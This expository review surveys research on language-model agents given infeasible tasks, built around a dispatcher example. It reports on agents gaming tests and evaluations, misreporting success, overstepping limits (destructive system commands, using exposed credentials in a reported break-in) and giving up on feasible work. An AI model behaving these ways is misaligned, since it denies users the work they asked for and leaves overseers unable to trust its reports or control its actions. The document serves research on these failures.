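A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An engineer can turn one into an agent by adding a *harness*, a program that gives the model a task, carries out the actions it writes, and feeds back the results. These agents write software, operate desktop computers and handle customers' orders. Like the van with two cold boxes, they sometimes receive a task that is infeasible because a file is missing, a tool has stopped working or the instructions contradict each other.

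### A goal written in a prompt

MIDCA keeps its goals on an agenda, so a change of goal is visible there. The agent in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* keeps its goals in a stack. When it forms a new goal, it puts that goal on top and can mark the previous one as deferred. After finishing the new goal, it resumes the old one. An engineer can tell from the stack which goal the agent is pursuing and which it has postponed.

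A typical language-model agent's goal is a passage in the *prompt*, the text that the model reads before it writes each action, and not an entry in a separate agenda. Suppose a dispatcher asks such an agent for a cold delivery to each of the three clinics today, but the depot has only two cold boxes. If the agent sends clinic 3 a warm box, it has acted as if its goal were delivered(3), but the request in the prompt stays the same and no program has replaced cold(3) with delivered(3). The dispatcher would have to infer the change from the agent's actions and messages, and even then may not be able to tell whether the agent weakened the goal deliberately or lost track of the word "cold".

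*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks inside models for a state that works as a goal. The evidence suggests that a model frequently re-reads the task text, works out how far it has got and selects the next operation, rather than forming one representation of the goal at the start and carrying it forward. This counts as having a goal on Rao and Georgeff's account of BDI agents, which also consult a stored plan on every cycle, but not on theories that require a single representation lasting throughout the task, like an entry in a goal stack.

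An agent that re-reads its prompt can recover the original goal, much like the first entry in a goal trajectory. If a third cold box turns up, the agent can still find the request for clinic 3, unless the harness has cut the early text to save space. But the prompt might not contain later entries that show how the agent changed the goal.

An agent can also stick to its original instructions when the goal should change. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent handles purchase orders while new messages change the budget and supplier rules. Agents missed some of these messages and often failed to revise decisions they had already made.

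*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tests how much an agent's behaviour depends on the task text by replacing that text with a meaningless string of letters. The agent still sees its earlier actions and the actions now available, and it can either act or ask a question. The test collects ten responses from each model at each of 400 moments from three simulated environments. An agent that keeps acting must be basing its actions on the situation, since it has no readable goal.

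### Responses and their classical counterparts

With two cold boxes and three orders, the dispatcher's agent could respond in at least eight ways:

| Response | Closest operation in the catalogue | Counterpart in classical planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that three cold deliveries are impossible | Retraction, if it then stops | A report that no plan exists |
| Asks which clinic should go without | None until the dispatcher answers | None, except in mixed-initiative systems |
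| Sends clinic 3 a warm box and says so | Generalization | Planning for the weaker goal |
| Sends clinic 3 a warm box and reports "three deliveries" | Generalization | The same, but with the new goal on record |
| Makes the tracking screen show three cold deliveries | Substitution, in the everyday sense | None |
| Keeps looking for a third cold box | Identity | Further search for the same goal |
| Reports three cold deliveries after making two | None | None |
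| Promises a cold delivery tomorrow, with no way to arrange it | None, though it resembles deferral | None |

A classical planner cannot pursue a score in place of its goal, because its only test of success is whether the plan achieves the goal. It also does not write its own account of the outcome. A language model does, and it generates that report the same way it generates any other text, so the report may not match what the agent did.

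Promises like the one in the last row are common. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four openly available models without tools on requests they could not fulfil, such as setting a reminder. The models promised something they could not deliver in 37.2% of responses, claimed to have already done it in another 8.7%, and openly declined in 41.2%. To postpone a goal, an agent needs an agenda and something to bring the goal back, and these models had neither. Even when given a memory tool, the models said in 10.4% of responses that they had saved a preference when they had not used the tool.

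*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a person's phone, includes shopping tasks in which the preferred item is unavailable. The agent should tell the user, then buy an acceptable alternative or stop. Some agents kept trying to get the same item (identity, in the catalogue's terms), some bought a different one without asking (everyday substitution), and some skipped it (retraction). Any of these could be reasonable with the user's permission, but the agents kept or changed the user's goal without consulting them.

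The harness can rule out some responses. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) includes the instructions for an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. These instructions let the agent declare a task infeasible but forbid it to ask the user for clarification. If this agent doesn't ask, the reason is its instructions rather than its judgement.

### Early tests on problems without solutions

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports how OpenAI's o1-preview handled unsolvable planning problems in a version of the blocks world with disguised names. The model correctly identified 16% of the problems as unsolvable. It returned an empty plan for 5% and a full but useless plan for the other 79%. It also sometimes claimed that a solvable problem had no solution.

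In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no definite answer or rested on a false premise. Training a model to reason at length made it 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a partial explanation, suggesting that reasoning models detect that a problem is unsolvable but do not report it. These tests involved single answers. Agents face a further difficulty because they may discover the obstacle only after starting work.

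Early benchmarks for agents, such as WebArena and the original OSWorld, used short tasks on websites and desktop computers. By 2026 leading agents completed about 80% of the original OSWorld tasks. The best agent tested on the harder OSWorld 2.0, based on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed only 20.6%. The newer benchmark excludes tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous after checking, so a low score shows that an agent has trouble with long but possible tasks. Other tests measure how agents respond to impossible tasks.

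### When the request and the test disagree

Impossible tasks are useful for research because, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains, any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) applied this idea to programming. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks, each with a written description of what the code should do and a set of automatic tests. In some versions, they changed one expected result to contradict the description. In others, they kept the original test and added a second one that contradicted it. They told the agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass every test only by violating its instructions.

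When one expected test result was changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of the short programming problems. When two tests contradicted each other, it passed 54% of the software project tasks. The automatically generated contradictions were not always valid, so for the software projects the researchers discarded any that the original correct solution could pass. They could not run this check on the short problems because they had no standard solutions for them.

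In many of these tasks, an agent can still write the code that the description asks for, but that code cannot pass the tests. An agent that writes correct code and reports the faulty test has done what its user wanted, even though it fails the automatic tests. An agent that passes has replaced the goal of writing correct code with the goal of passing the tests. Unlike replacing flu-A with flu-B, this replacement may not serve any of the user's purposes.

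On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate of improper passes fell from 92% with a looser prompt to 1% with the strictest, which told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. OpenAI's o3 model improved less, and still passed 33% with the strictest prompt. The loosest prompt asked the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests. No program can do both, just as no plan can achieve on(A, B) ∧ on(B, A). That contradiction does not explain the whole effect, because GPT-5 still passed more than 85% of the tasks with another prompt that left out the request to pass the tests.

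In the main experiment, agents could submit several attempts and received feedback on failed tests. Letting them end the task by asking for human intervention also reduced cheating. On real projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, so the option did not make agents give up on much feasible work.

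Agents also pursue the measured result when the original task is possible. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a post on the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

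| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The standard method measures how well the agent achieves the requested goal, while counting cheating as success measures how well it obtains a good score. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

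### Pressing on with infeasible tasks

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, define *blind goal-directedness* as a tendency to pursue a user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible. They tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks, 30 of which had contradictory or infeasible goals. One of these was to reserve 20,000 gigabytes of disk space as extra memory, and another involved finding a YouTube video from 46 years ago.

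On these 30 tasks, the agents showed intent to pursue the goal in 87.4% of cases and fully carried it out in 28.9%, partly because nearly half of the tasks are impossible to complete. Failed attempts can still cause damage. When the usual program could not reserve the disk space, some agents tried more powerful system commands, which sometimes left the simulated computer unable to start.

In other tasks the agent could perform the action, but doing so defeated the action's stated purpose. For example, one user wanted to protect confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them. Agents often overlooked the contradiction even though the prompt included the reason for the action, whereas the planner in the town-centre example had no record of why it should secure the town.

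The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced this behaviour, so the 87.4% figure does not estimate how often agents behave this way in everyday use. An agent that refused every request would have had a perfect score. Another language model scored the agents, but its judgements matched those of human judges in about 94% of the cases they checked.

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made feasible tasks infeasible by taking away tools. They had three models solve each original task, identified the tools that all the successful runs had used, and removed those tools. This produced 1,036 tasks. People checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that about 95% were infeasible.

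The researchers told each model to judge, before starting, whether the task was feasible. Averaged over four sources, the models wrongly continued on between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% of tasks. Results were worst on a set of customer-service tasks with long chains of dependent steps, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1%. Continuing until failure used 2.3 to 5 times as many *tokens* (the units in which models process text) as stopping correctly.

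GPT-5.5 stopped on more than three-quarters of the infeasible tasks, whereas o1-preview recognized only 16% of its unsolvable problems. The difference overstates the progress, because the 2026 models chose from a list of tools and were told to check feasibility first.

Agents wrongly continued less often when one model made a plan and another carried it out. Across eight pairs of models, the rate ranged from 2.6% to 19.6% of tasks. Changing the planner affected the rate much more than changing the model that acted. Cheng and colleagues suggest that writing a plan first reveals the missing tool. Reasoning before acting lowered the rate by 14.6 percentage points in two medium-sized Qwen models but raised it by 4.7 points in the largest.

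A low false-continue rate could also come from stopping too readily, because the rate covers only infeasible tasks and would be zero for a pair that stopped every time. The study also reports that some models completed tasks without the tools they needed, perhaps because they had memorized the answers. But its counts of these successes match the numbers of false continues for every model and dataset, so they may include runs in which the agent continued without giving a correct answer.

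Some models are more persistent than others even when the goals are achievable. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a task in which people and models could switch to a better goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each. GPT-5 was also more biased toward its current goal than people were on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less biased than people and completed about as many goals as they did.

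In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's investigation, cited in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the contributing patterns. One agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued.

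### False reports of success

If an agent changes its goal without leaving a record, its final message may be the only account of what it did, and these messages are often wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that operate simulated personal apps, where a database shows what each agent changed. Among agents designed to announce that they have finished, 75.8% of failures included a false claim of success. The rate for individual models ranged from 13% to 89% within each benchmark. False claims were more frequent on easier tasks, where agents declared success after looking at very little.

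Using another language model to check the work does not solve the problem of false success, because the checking model tends to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent succeeded. Simpler statistical classifiers reliably detected false success within each benchmark.

A false report can hide that an agent pursued a smaller goal than the one it was given. In the review tasks of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Leaving out a file is like dropping clinic 3 from the van's deliveries. The omission might be justified if the agent disclosed it, but 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, ended in a misleading report. Some agents claimed a complete review, and others did not mention the gap. The claims of completeness contradicted the record of the agent's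 own work, so the agent had the information to report accurately.

These studies do not show that the agents meant to deceive anyone. The user receives the same misleading report whether the agent skipped a file deliberately, lost count, or wrote the kind of closing message that usually follows a review.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) measures honest reporting separately from skill at the task. Each model receives a fixed record of a task that has already failed, for example because a web page did not load, and writes only the final response. The test covers 100 blocked tasks and 3,600 responses from six models. Under a policy that required a structured report, models made substantially fewer false claims of success, and most responses remained useful. For the dispatcher's agent, a structured report might list the delivery each clinic asked for and the delivery it received.

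### Giving up on feasible tasks

An agent that refuses every task will correctly decline the infeasible ones. To detect this, researchers pair each infeasible task with a similar feasible one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) contains 263 such pairs in 42 simulated environments. If an agent gets credit for a pair only when it handles both tasks correctly, an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

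Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 for both errors. One task asked the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed, so the agent should report that this was impossible. In the feasible version, it should recover the records. Across 64 blocked tasks in a command-line environment, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 (84.4%) but gave the required response in only 26 (40.6%).

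Not all of the gap comes from agents that knew a task was impossible and carried on anyway. To count as correct, an agent had to use a special action for abandoning the task and give the right reason, so one that explained the problem clearly but did not use the action would have failed.

The researchers then used an automatic search to improve the harness without retraining the model. One search rewarded only correct stopping on blocked tasks, and the other also rewarded solving feasible ones. They tested the results on new tasks from an online shop:

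| Harness | Blocked tasks handled correctly, of 32 | Feasible tasks solved, of 32 | Total, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Selected for stopping only | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Selected for both | 10 | 19 | 29 |

Selecting only for correct stopping did not make the agent better at stopping correctly on new tasks, and it more than halved the number of feasible tasks the agent solved. Selecting for both correct stopping and solving feasible tasks did no harm, but two extra successes in single runs are not reliable evidence of an improvement.

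In the command-line environment, the harness selected for stopping solved about 8 percentage points fewer feasible tasks than the other harness but wrongly abandoned only about 4 points more, so giving up explains only part of the difference. Some of the rest may be chance, or the changes to the harness may have made the agent worse at solving tasks.

The agent had the most trouble with obstacles that appeared only after it had started work. On the 11 new shopping tasks of this type, it earned no credit with either the original harness or the selected ones. These cases most resemble the flooded road between clinics 2 and 3, where the agent starts with a good plan and has to reconsider it halfway.

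Asking the user can avoid both errors, but an agent that asks too many questions is of little use. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents by 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of an agent's questions that address a real obstacle and recall R is the share of obstacles it asks about. On a task with five obstacles, an agent that asks five questions, four of them about different obstacles, scores 0.8. One that asks 50 questions, only five of them relevant but together covering every obstacle, scores 0.18, and one that never asks scores zero. Training a medium-sized model with a reward based on this score improved its questions and its success at the tasks, including in areas it wasn't trained on.

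OSWorld 2.0 has six tasks that require the agent to ask its user something. On these, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the available credit and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%, though six tasks are too few to rank the models. In some weaker runs, the agent submitted an incomplete application instead of asking for missing financial evidence.

*AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests whether an agent can get permission for a new goal. In some tasks, the requested item is unavailable or an added constraint makes the goal unreachable. The agent has to notice this, tell a simulated user and ask for an alternative. Only the user knows which alternative is acceptable. The score depends on whether the agent asked as well as whether it completed the task, so an agent that guesses correctly without asking does not earn full credit.

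### Estimates, proofs and explicit goals

Language-model agents differ from classical planners in how they determine that a task is impossible. A classical planner can sometimes prove that no plan exists, for example when the goal is on(A, B) ∧ on(B, A). A language model usually estimates feasibility from the text in its context, and its estimate can be wrong in either direction.

Chen and colleagues measured these estimates separately by asking the model how likely each task was to be feasible. With the original harness, GPT-5.5 gave a random feasible task a higher probability than a random blocked one 89% of the time on the command-line tasks, but only 63% on the shopping tasks. Guessing would achieve 50%. Both selected harnesses raised the shopping figure above 80%, but one solved 9 of the 32 feasible tasks and the other 19, so better estimates did not guarantee better decisions.

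*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) creates unsolvable tasks by withholding information, adding contradictory constraints, or removing a tool or an image. In each case the agent lacks a precondition and cannot restore it, as in making tea without a cup. A planner with a complete description of such a task could prove that it has no solution, but people rarely describe tasks to agents in terms of atoms and operators.

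A language model can write that description itself. In *NL2Plan* (2024), a model turns a short text into a formal planning problem, and a classical planner tries to solve it. In two of the system's five failures, the planner reported that it had found no plan instead of returning an invalid one. It gave no such warning in the other three. Even a proof that no plan exists would apply only to the formal version of the task. If the language model left out the fact that the dispatcher can borrow a cold box, the planner could correctly prove that the formal version has no solution even though the real task has one.

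Some harnesses also give language models explicit goals. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) proposes storing goals, subgoals and prerequisites in a graph outside the model. If a delivery fails, the graph can show which prerequisite was missing. So far, the evidence that this improves performance comes only from the video game Minecraft. The approach relies on the language model to judge whether it has achieved a goal. If the model wrongly marks cold(3) as achieved, the graph will contain the same false claim as the model's report. The paper therefore recommends checking important results in the environment.

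The options to stop in the studies by Chen, Cheng, Zhong and their colleagues let a model explicitly drop the whole task, but not weaken cold(3) to delivered(3) while keeping the other two deliveries. An engineer could add that option by requiring the agent to record its new goal and its reason before sending a warm box. The harness could then show the dispatcher the old and new goals side by side and wait for approval. It would also have to check the temperature of each box that left the depot, to catch an agent that sent a warm box without recording the change.
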